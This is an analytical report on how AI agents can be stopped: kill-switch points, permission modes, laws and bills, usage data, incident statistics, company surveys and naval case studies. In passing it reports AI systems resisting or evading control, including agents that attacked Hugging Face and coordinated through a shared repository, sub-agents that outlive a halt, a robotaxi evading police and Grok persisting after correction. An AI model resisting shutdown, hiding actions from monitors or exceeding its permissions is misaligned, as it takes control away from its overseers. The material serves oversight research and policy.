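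Waiting for a reviewer's approval can also end a task by accident. AgentCore, another AWS service for running agents, regularly checks whether each session still responds. If a developer writes the waiting step so that it blocks these checks, AgentCore ends the session after 15 minutes.

AWS and Anthropic disagree about whether a language model should make the final judgement of risk. AWS says it must not if it is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker's text could cause it to rate the request as harmless. AWS wants fixed rules to decide, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Anthropic's classifier is a language model, but it is not shown web pages or files, which removes much of the content AWS is worried about. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they cannot be used to determine whether "clean up my branches" includes the copies that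 colleagues use. A company could use both, with fixed rules for a few actions that are never acceptable and a model for the rest.

AWS also recommends logging when each reviewer received a request and when they answered. The difference is the delay at the approval gate. A company that kept similar records for its stop orders could measure its authorisation delay.

### What a stop has to reach

A permission mode cannot stop an agent that is already doing damage. Suppose an agent deleting customer records has started two sub-agents on another server. If an engineer ends the main program, the sub-agents may carry on, their passwords remain valid, and the storage service still has deletions in its queue.

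Perez identifies six places at which someone could halt an agent. Each leaves something running or undone.

| Where the stop acts | What may remain | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route | Company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Other copies, or a new one started elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
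| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Equipment already in use, since export controls cover purchase, not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Effects on outside systems, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

An engineer's best first move is often to withdraw the agent's passwords. This cuts off every copy that relies on them, including sub-agents nobody has located. But a sub-agent with its own password is unaffected, and some services keep accepting an old login until it expires. Cutting the network connection works on all the programs behind it at once, but it can also lock out the engineer trying to shut them down remotely.

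Neither measure clears the storage service's queue. Somebody has to cancel those in-flight actions at the service itself, which may belong to another company. After that, the engineer can end the remaining programs, preferably once the logs are safe. The logs show what the agent changed and what still needs repair, and shutting down first may destroy them.

Stopping everything at once is hard because control is divided, as the table shows. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents, and stress that responsibility is spread across developers, companies using the agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A group of agents can also add a place that nobody planned for, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared software repository. Perez notes that such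 a repository is missing from his own list.

A company can find out what its stop procedure would halt by rehearsing it, as military bases must now rehearse their counter-drone procedures. It could start a harmless agent with a few sub-agents, have someone order a halt without warning the duty manager, then time each step and count what was still running. According to Perez, Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own AI products requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each change takes to reach every place the system runs.

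Few organisations seem to have tested whether they can stop a running AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by Kiteworks, a software company, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The survey may exaggerate a problem that Kiteworks' products address, and the 79% includes any companies whose untested shutdown method would work.

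### When a stop reaches too far

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Anthropic disputed the need for the order and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

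Security companies quoted by ITPro worry about the same effect on a larger scale. Gary Barlet of Illumio points out that businesses build their work around a model, so its sudden withdrawal could disrupt them. Smaller companies may be worse off because they are more likely to depend on a single model. The security companies have a commercial interest in customers preparing for a shutdown, but the Anthropic case shows that the problem is real, at least when a developer has no narrower stop.

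The break-even formula shows roughly how much a broad stop changes the decision. In the original example, a mistaken halt cost $20,000 and a review was worth a delay of up to 162 seconds. If the only available stop shuts down a model that a thousand such companies use, and a mistake costs $20 million, the break-even delay rises to 45 hours, with everything else unchanged. An engineer acting alone can reasonably have authority to halt one agent, but someone senior should decide whether to shut down the model. If the broad stop is the only one, the harmful agent keeps running while senior people deliberate.

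California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, partly addressed the harm that stopping a system can cause. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, but also to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez credits it as the first proposal to take such harm into account.

### Which laws require a stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or make stopping possible.

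| Law | Who may order or carry out the stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing the system, or the company using it; authorities can act on its market availability | The overseer sees a need, or the company has reason to think the system poses a risk |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
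| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Provider or regulator | Illegal content, a refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Provider or regulator | A major security threat or a refusal to make corrections |
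| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider, by revoking a customer's licence | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made |

The proportion depends on how Perez counted. His forty include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting these as one would make the proportion seven out of 28. He also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving. It is more telling that only the EU Act, Korea's older Act and Vietnam's law are aimed at an AI system while it is running. The others provide for suspending a service, ending a licence or ordering a company to stop breaking the rules.

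Giving many people the authority to stop a system does not necessarily make a stop faster. Korea's older Act lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown from the developer, the user or another agency. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no single body is responsible for acting. Similarly, each of the riders who walked past the man on the escalator could have pressed the button.

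Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have frameworks under which they may delay or withhold a dangerous model, but Perez found no commitment in them to be able to interrupt a model already in use. OpenAI's framework, for example, provides for halting further development, which would not stop an agent that a customer is already running.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure, to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), a company using such a system must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

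Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that clears log files would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

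When the articles do apply, no public authority may press the stop button. The company using the system will judge whether the risk is serious enough to suspend it. Perez criticises this arrangement, although it allows a faster stop because the overseer is already watching and does not have to persuade an official. It works less well if the company profits from leaving the system on.

The authorities' own powers are much slower. Authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system within up to 15 working days. Companies generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. These time limits may suit a biased hiring program, but an agent that deletes fifty files a second would finish long before anyone read the report.

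The Act also doesn't define "safe state". Halting an agent that has sub-agents and queued requests could be safe at one of the places in Perez's table and unsafe at another. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties, even if the original developer still runs the model and is the only one able to switch it off.

### American bills and California's order

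The US has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a stop. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would order the developer to act rather than operate a switch themselves. The developer would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had done so.

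The bill's triggers include cases where a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors or, through unintended conduct, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response has to be proportionate. Before resorting to a full shutdown, officials could have the developer block suspicious accounts, disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. They could also require the developer to move dependent services to an older version. These options remove much of the objection to broad shutdowns, if the developer has already built the narrower controls.

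An emergency order under the bill would still be a slow way to stop a fast system. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, and the department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The developer could halt its own system in the meantime without asking anyone. The government's power would matter mainly if the developer refused to act, and defying an emergency order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

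The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only developers that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer does not offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill as introduced might therefore not have applied to the attack.

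Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the developer decide when to use it. That would avoid the delay of consulting several departments, but the developer would have to judge whether a danger justifies losing its own revenue. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to pass the bill without a vote. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection prevented the bill from passing without a vote but did not defeat it, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

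A third approach is to stop development. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could prevent the company from finishing a more dangerous system, but would not by itself stop agents already in use.

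None of these bills had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the end of the session. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that a kill switch was among the proposals under discussion, but that Congress had not agreed on what a final law should include. Bills that have not passed will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of both chambers, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

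California has gone only slightly further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible. The order does not impose one, as The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) makes clear. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) adds that, under the proposal, an independent organisation would keep checking that the switch works. Such checks would be valuable if they covered sub-agents and queued actions as well as the model, since a test of the model alone could succeed while an agent's earlier instructions were still being carried out elsewhere.

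A narrower California bill, the PAUSE Act, did not pass but came closest to specifying what should happen while a person decides. If a user of a companion chatbot twice gave credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to pause the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The company would not have needed anyone's permission to start the pause, and the chatbot would have stayed paused if the moderator was slow. Pausing a chatbot also carries a risk for someone in distress, which is a reason for moderators to respond quickly.

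## Usage records, surveys and incident databases on stopping AI

Settings and laws determine who may stop an AI agent, but they don't show how often anyone does. Anthropic has published some figures on how often people stop Claude Code. The other evidence comes from a database of AI incidents and surveys of companies.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, perhaps by reflex, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". But attentive users would also accept nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

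Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each refuse 70, giving both an acceptance rate of 93%. The careful user refuses all 20 harmful requests, plus 50 harmless ones because there is a better way to do the job. The careless user refuses 70 at random, which stops only one or two of the harmful ones.

Harmful requests seem to be rare, since Anthropic could gather only 52 real overeager actions to test auto mode. Users therefore probably have reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the agent's approach, for most of the 7% of requests they refuse.

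Acceptance rates for different kinds of request would help to show whether users accept requests because they are harmless or because they aren't reading them. Users who accept 98% of requests to tidy code but only 60% of requests to delete files are probably reading them, while users who accept 93% of both probably aren't. Response times would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. The most direct test would be to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of accepted requests and count how many the users should have refused.

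### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced Claude Code users between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

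Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions (human in the loop) to monitoring them (human on the loop). A new user who checks each action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent proceed and steps in when something looks wrong.

The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Both are averages over everyone with similar experience, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while warier users may have stopped using it. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3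 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Even if users do switch to monitoring, they may not catch more harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the published categories don't separate those from minor ones, such as a note about which file to edit. Claude, Anthropic's model, also assigned the interruptions to these categories.

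The figures also do not show that monitoring catches harm sooner, since an interruption comes after the agent has started. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, long enough for the agent in the earlier example to delete 2,250 files. Suppose 100 harmful actions would each do the same damage if completed. A user who reviews each action before it runs refuses 40 and approves 60. A user who monitors the agent instead stops 60, each after half the damage is done, and misses 40. The monitoring user stops more harmful actions, but the total damage equals that of 70 completed actions, compared with 60 for the user who reviews each action.

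The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn, though the figure has since fallen somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software vendor's own data, classes more than 80% of long-running turns as having little supervision, and a user who has stopped watching can't interrupt a turn, whatever the permission mode allows.

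Claude Code also pauses to ask users questions. On the hardest tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. These pauses work as approval gates, but they occur only when the agent detects that it is uncertain. If an agent deleting files misread a folder name and detected no uncertainty, it would continue without asking.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, but the proportion with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, since the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, though Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests.

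### Who stopped harmful AI systems

Usage records mostly cover ordinary work. To study cases in which something went wrong, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses dating back to 2003. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under the same written instructions. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

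| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Institutions accounted for 209 of the 241 stops (87%) and built-in cut-offs for 13%.

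Many of these stops came too late to count as interrupts, if an interrupt must end an action before it is complete. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car had killed a pedestrian, and US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Perez counts all three as stops because they ended a deployment that could have done further harm. Yet when a shopping centre withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, he classes the case as having no stop because the harm was already complete. It is hard to see how the robot case differs from Uber's suspension.

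The 80% is also a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. Suppose 1,000 systems start to misbehave and people stop 900 of them in time. Journalists report 45 of the successes and 90 of the 100 failures. A database built from their reports would show no stop in two-thirds of cases, when the true failure rate was 10%. The real database includes some near misses, but nobody knows how many.

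Comparisons within the database may be more informative. The share of systems that were stopped was 18% for those that only produced an output, 23% for those that assisted a human decision and 32% for agentic ones, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The pattern remained when Perez accounted for the type of harm. Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

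### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez then examined what could have stopped the 972 systems that were not stopped. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable because the technology to carry it out or the authority to require it was missing. He found no case in which stopping would have been impossible in principle.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
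|---|---|---|
| Produces an output only | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

Overall, authority was missing four times as often as technology, but among agentic systems technology was missing more often. Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases of physical harm, but in only 11 of 139 cases of economic harm.

"Authority" here means the legal power to stop a system, rather than the duty manager's permission. Perez's typical case is COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented racial bias in its scores, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other body halted it. No one was waiting for a manager's approval to stop it. The 506 cases are therefore evidence of gaps in the law, and they don't show how often a delay in authorisation let harm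 continue.

Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Only 6 involved software agents, too few to support any general claim about them.

Of the 120 incidents involving agentic systems in Perez's figures, 38 were stopped and 35 had no stop available. The figures imply that in the other 47, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. People may have noticed too late, misjudged the danger or lacked permission from their superiors. The classification doesn't record which, so someone would need to reread the cases to find out.

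Even the number 47 is uncertain, because most of the disagreement between the two models was over whether a stop was unused or absent. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, either category is reasonable. The models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so 47 is more likely to be too high than too low.

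The table below gives the models' agreement before Perez resolved their differences. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. The models can also agree and be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed five. The finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly robust, since the share rises slightly to 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout.

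The split between missing authority and missing technology is much weaker. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and one of his rules favours authority. That rule classes harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as missing authority, because victims mainly lack a right to have the content removed. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 cases classed as missing authority. Reliable screening of such content before publication isn't technically feasible, so someone could equally class these cases as missing technology. If all 249 were reclassified, missing technology would lead by 375 to 257.

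The rule has less effect on agentic systems, where only five cases were on the legal side to begin with. The evidence on these systems is weaker because the sample is small and the models' classifications matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before many companies used AI agents. Perez found only two systems that resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

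### What companies say they can stop

Surveys collect information about AI agents directly from companies, but security vendors paid for many of these surveys and benefit when buyers believe their agents are out of control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) presents answers from 445 IT and security professionals. The alliance is a non-profit, but Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

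Some 53% of respondents said agents in their organisation had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations". He appears to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who may not have known.

According to the alliance, detecting and responding to an incident takes hours or even days. This is the closest measure of stopping time in these surveys, but it combines detection time with response time. If a company needs a day to discover that an agent has copied customer data, letting its engineers halt the agent without permission would save very little time.

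The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports on another survey, with 418 responses. When an agent goes beyond its scope, 38% of respondents require human approval for the action and 24% require a log entry. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, according to Salivio (2026) in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*.

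An approval requirement can hold back an agent's action if the software recognises that the agent has left its scope. Logging the action doesn't prevent it, although the record may help someone repair the damage. Both answers describe company policy, which may not reach every agent. 82% of the organisations had found agents they didn't know about, and a company is unlikely to have applied its approval rule to an agent that nobody knew was running.

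Headlines can make survey results look worse than they are. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* describes a survey by Salt Security, another vendor, in which 17.5% of respondents could interrupt agents *automatically*. The other 82.5% may include companies where an engineer can stop an agent by hand within seconds. Only 12.5% said they fully tracked what their agents did, and an automatic interrupt can't respond to unrecorded actions.

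Gravitee (2026) similarly reports that 47% of agents at large US and British companies are neither actively monitored nor secured, and estimates that 1.5 million are "at risk of going rogue". The figures come from a survey of 750 technology executives. Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* dates the survey to December 2025 and notes that Gravitee sells software for managing the connections that agents use. The 47% figure is a reason to expect that problems will be detected late, but it doesn't show how many of these agents someone could stop after noticing a problem. An unmonitored agent may also be doing nothing risky.

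Many more companies say they could control AI agents than say they have tested their ability to do so. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, though only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes. By contrast, 79% of respondents in the Kiteworks survey mentioned earlier had no tested way to shut down an active agent. According to a press release carried by the news agency AAP, 30% of organisations have a robust, tested ability to reverse an agent's harmful actions.

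These surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between nine in ten and 30% doesn't measure overconfidence. Reversing an action is also different from stopping one. A company with good backups can restore deleted records even if it took an hour to halt the agent, but it can't recall a confidential file that the agent has emailed to a stranger. The testing is also self-reported, and a test might have involved only one idle agent.

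Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a more demanding check, a "stand-down drill" similar to the rehearsal described earlier. The organisation tests agents working as a team and confirms both that they have stopped and that they can no longer reach its systems.

### The missing stopping times

None of these sources records how many seconds passed between an alarm and a halt. Anthropic counts interruptions but doesn't report how long the agent had been going wrong. Perez records whether anything stopped a system, so Tay's withdrawal within a day and a cut-off that worked in a fraction of a second each count as one stop. The surveys give respondents' estimates in minutes, hours or days.

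No operator of AI agents appears to have published a set of such times by early December 2026. In November, the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, it lets a security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. That covers more of the places where an agent might keep running than closing its program does. But this only describes a capability, and even a quick shutdown begins only after someone has decided to use it. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

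To judge an authorisation rule, a company would have to record when the alarm sounded, when someone asked for permission and received it, when the stop command went out and when the last action ended. The total time alone would not be enough. Suppose two companies each take six minutes from alarm to halt. At one, an engineer spends five of those minutes trying to reach a manager. At the other, the engineer stops the agent within a minute, but a storage service works through queued deletions for five more. Pre-authorising the engineer would remove most of the delay at the first company but none at the second.

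## Military cases of late and mistaken fire

Some military disasters do have timed records, because investigators could reconstruct what a crew knew each minute from radio recordings, radar data and testimony.

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the US Navy (2018) released a copy of its report, with many passages blacked out, after a freedom of information request.

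| Time | Iraqi aircraft | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Flying south over the northern Gulf | The captain tells the watch officer to keep a close eye on it |
| 20:57 | Still approaching | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:03 | 80 km away | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning, and the watch officer replies "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 60 km | Nobody in the operations room notices |
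| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The watch officer notices the turn, orders a warning and has an ensign call the captain |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The operator sends two warnings, and a sailor goes on deck to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | | Both missiles hit |

The ensign tried the captain's cabin and then the bridge but could not find him. If firing had required the captain's personal permission, the crew could not have got it in time. But the released findings mention no request for permission to fire. They record that neither the second-in-command, who was in the operations room, nor the two officers on watch gave an order to engage.

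The ship was not ready to fire either. Its Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout the attack. The technician who operated it had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back. When the watch officer told the ensign to take over the weapons console, the second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up. The officers on watch believed the ship was at "Condition III White", while the captain believed it was at "Condition III Yellow". In American air defence, white means that an attack is unlikely and yellow that one is probable, so the captain thought he had left the ship more alert than it was.

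The US Navy findings leave it uncertain whether switching the gun to automatic would have saved the ship. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. The ship also held a steady course instead of turning to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

### Did the rules of engagement delay the Stark?

The rules in force included the usual right and duty of self-defence, and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". They also called for first asking an unknown aircraft to identify itself, then warning it if it kept coming, and finally doing something to get its attention.

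Sharp found these rules sufficient for the ship to warn the aircraft and defend itself, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. He concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if it had used its weapons properly, and he accused the captain of "laxness" (the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both left the service (the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*).

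The Naval Institute article objects, with some justification, that being authorised to fire is not the same as being expected to. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Iraqi aircraft had flown two similar attack runs over the Gulf that morning. The watch assumed that this aircraft would also fly past, and organised themselves to collect data for the report they would have to file if they issued a warning.

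That may excuse an officer for not shooting at 21:03, but not for failing to send a radio message. Warning a harmless aircraft does little damage, so under the break-even model almost no delay for approval is justified. Yet the warning is the only action in the released findings for which someone clearly asked permission and had to wait. The operator asked when the fighter was 80 kilometres away and sent the message five minutes later, when the fighter was 22 kilometres away and had already fired. Nobody can know whether the pilot would have turned back if he had heard the warning earlier.

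The Stark's crew had the authority to fire but did not recognise the attack until they had about two minutes left. The case is therefore a poor example of a ship being hit because its crew had to ask for permission to shoot. Wider authority would have helped only if it had also made the crew more ready to use it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Because of the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules that clarified their authority to act against hostile intent, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The rules emphasised that a ship did not have to be shot at before it acted.

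On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the Stark attack, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, reconstructed the seven-minute flight in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The times below are in GMT.

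| Time | Airliner | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also uses | Radar detects it 87 km away |
| 06:50 | Climbing | An operator reports a signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters, and radio warnings continue |
| 06:51 | 52 km away | The captain tells his superior that he will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; the superior agrees but tells him to warn it first |
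| 06:52 | 37 km away, passing 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 29 km away, still climbing | The last warning goes out, and a petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | Climbing to 13,500 feet | The captain orders the launch and turns the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner |

Captain Will Rogers had to turn a key to authorise this shot, and he first asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American forces in the area, to approve it. Less did so within about a minute, adding little delay. But he had only the ship's description of an approaching F-14 to judge by, so he could not catch an error in it.

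Rogers had the same problem on his own ship. He was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, one of his two guns had jammed, and he was relying on others to track the aircraft. Most of what they told him about it was wrong.

The F-14 report probably began with a device for querying transponders. Its operator had set it to the distance of the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner away from there, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The signal appeared only once, but the airliner kept the F-14 label. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

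The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer's own display would have shown the aircraft climbing. He was reportedly yelling by the end. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, which showed the true altitude. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude as it changed.

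Rogers's adviser wanted to fire at 37 kilometres, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an attacking aircraft might give off. That gained him more than a minute. Waiting made his information worse, because the false reports of a descent arrived during that time and nobody checked the one number that might have changed his mind.

### What the Vincennes inquiry blamed

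Reviewers of the report disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter in so short a time.

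Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone reported a fighter, and he believed that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way under that label. If Crowe is right, the default label did more damage than the mistaken signal. Under it, somebody had to prove within minutes that the aircraft was harmless, much as under a weapons-free order.

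Fogarty concluded that Rogers had decided correctly on the information he had. Crowe agreed and held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight it had started. The Navy disciplined nobody. Crist had written a letter of censure to the captain's air adviser, but the defence secretary had him withdraw it. The secretary also promised to change the displays and provide psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

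The Navy was investigating itself, so its verdict on who was at fault deserves less trust than its timeline, which rests largely on the ship's data tapes. Those tapes contradicted Crowe's first announcement. He had said the aircraft was diving outside the airliners' usual corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, but the inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

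The Navy punished the Stark's captain for not shooting, and the captain in the second case shot too soon. The revised rules and the memory of the Stark probably lowered the threshold for firing, and Crowe listed the Stark among the events on every commander's mind. But the old rules also allowed a captain to fire at an aircraft he believed was about to attack, so a captain who had heard "F-14, descending, not answering" might well have fired under either set of rules.

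### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes got the altitude wrong, although the ship's computer had it right. In the 2003 Iraq war, the first error came from a computer, and the crew trusted it.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery detected it. The system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored description of one. The battery queried the jet's transponder and got no reply, probably because it had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

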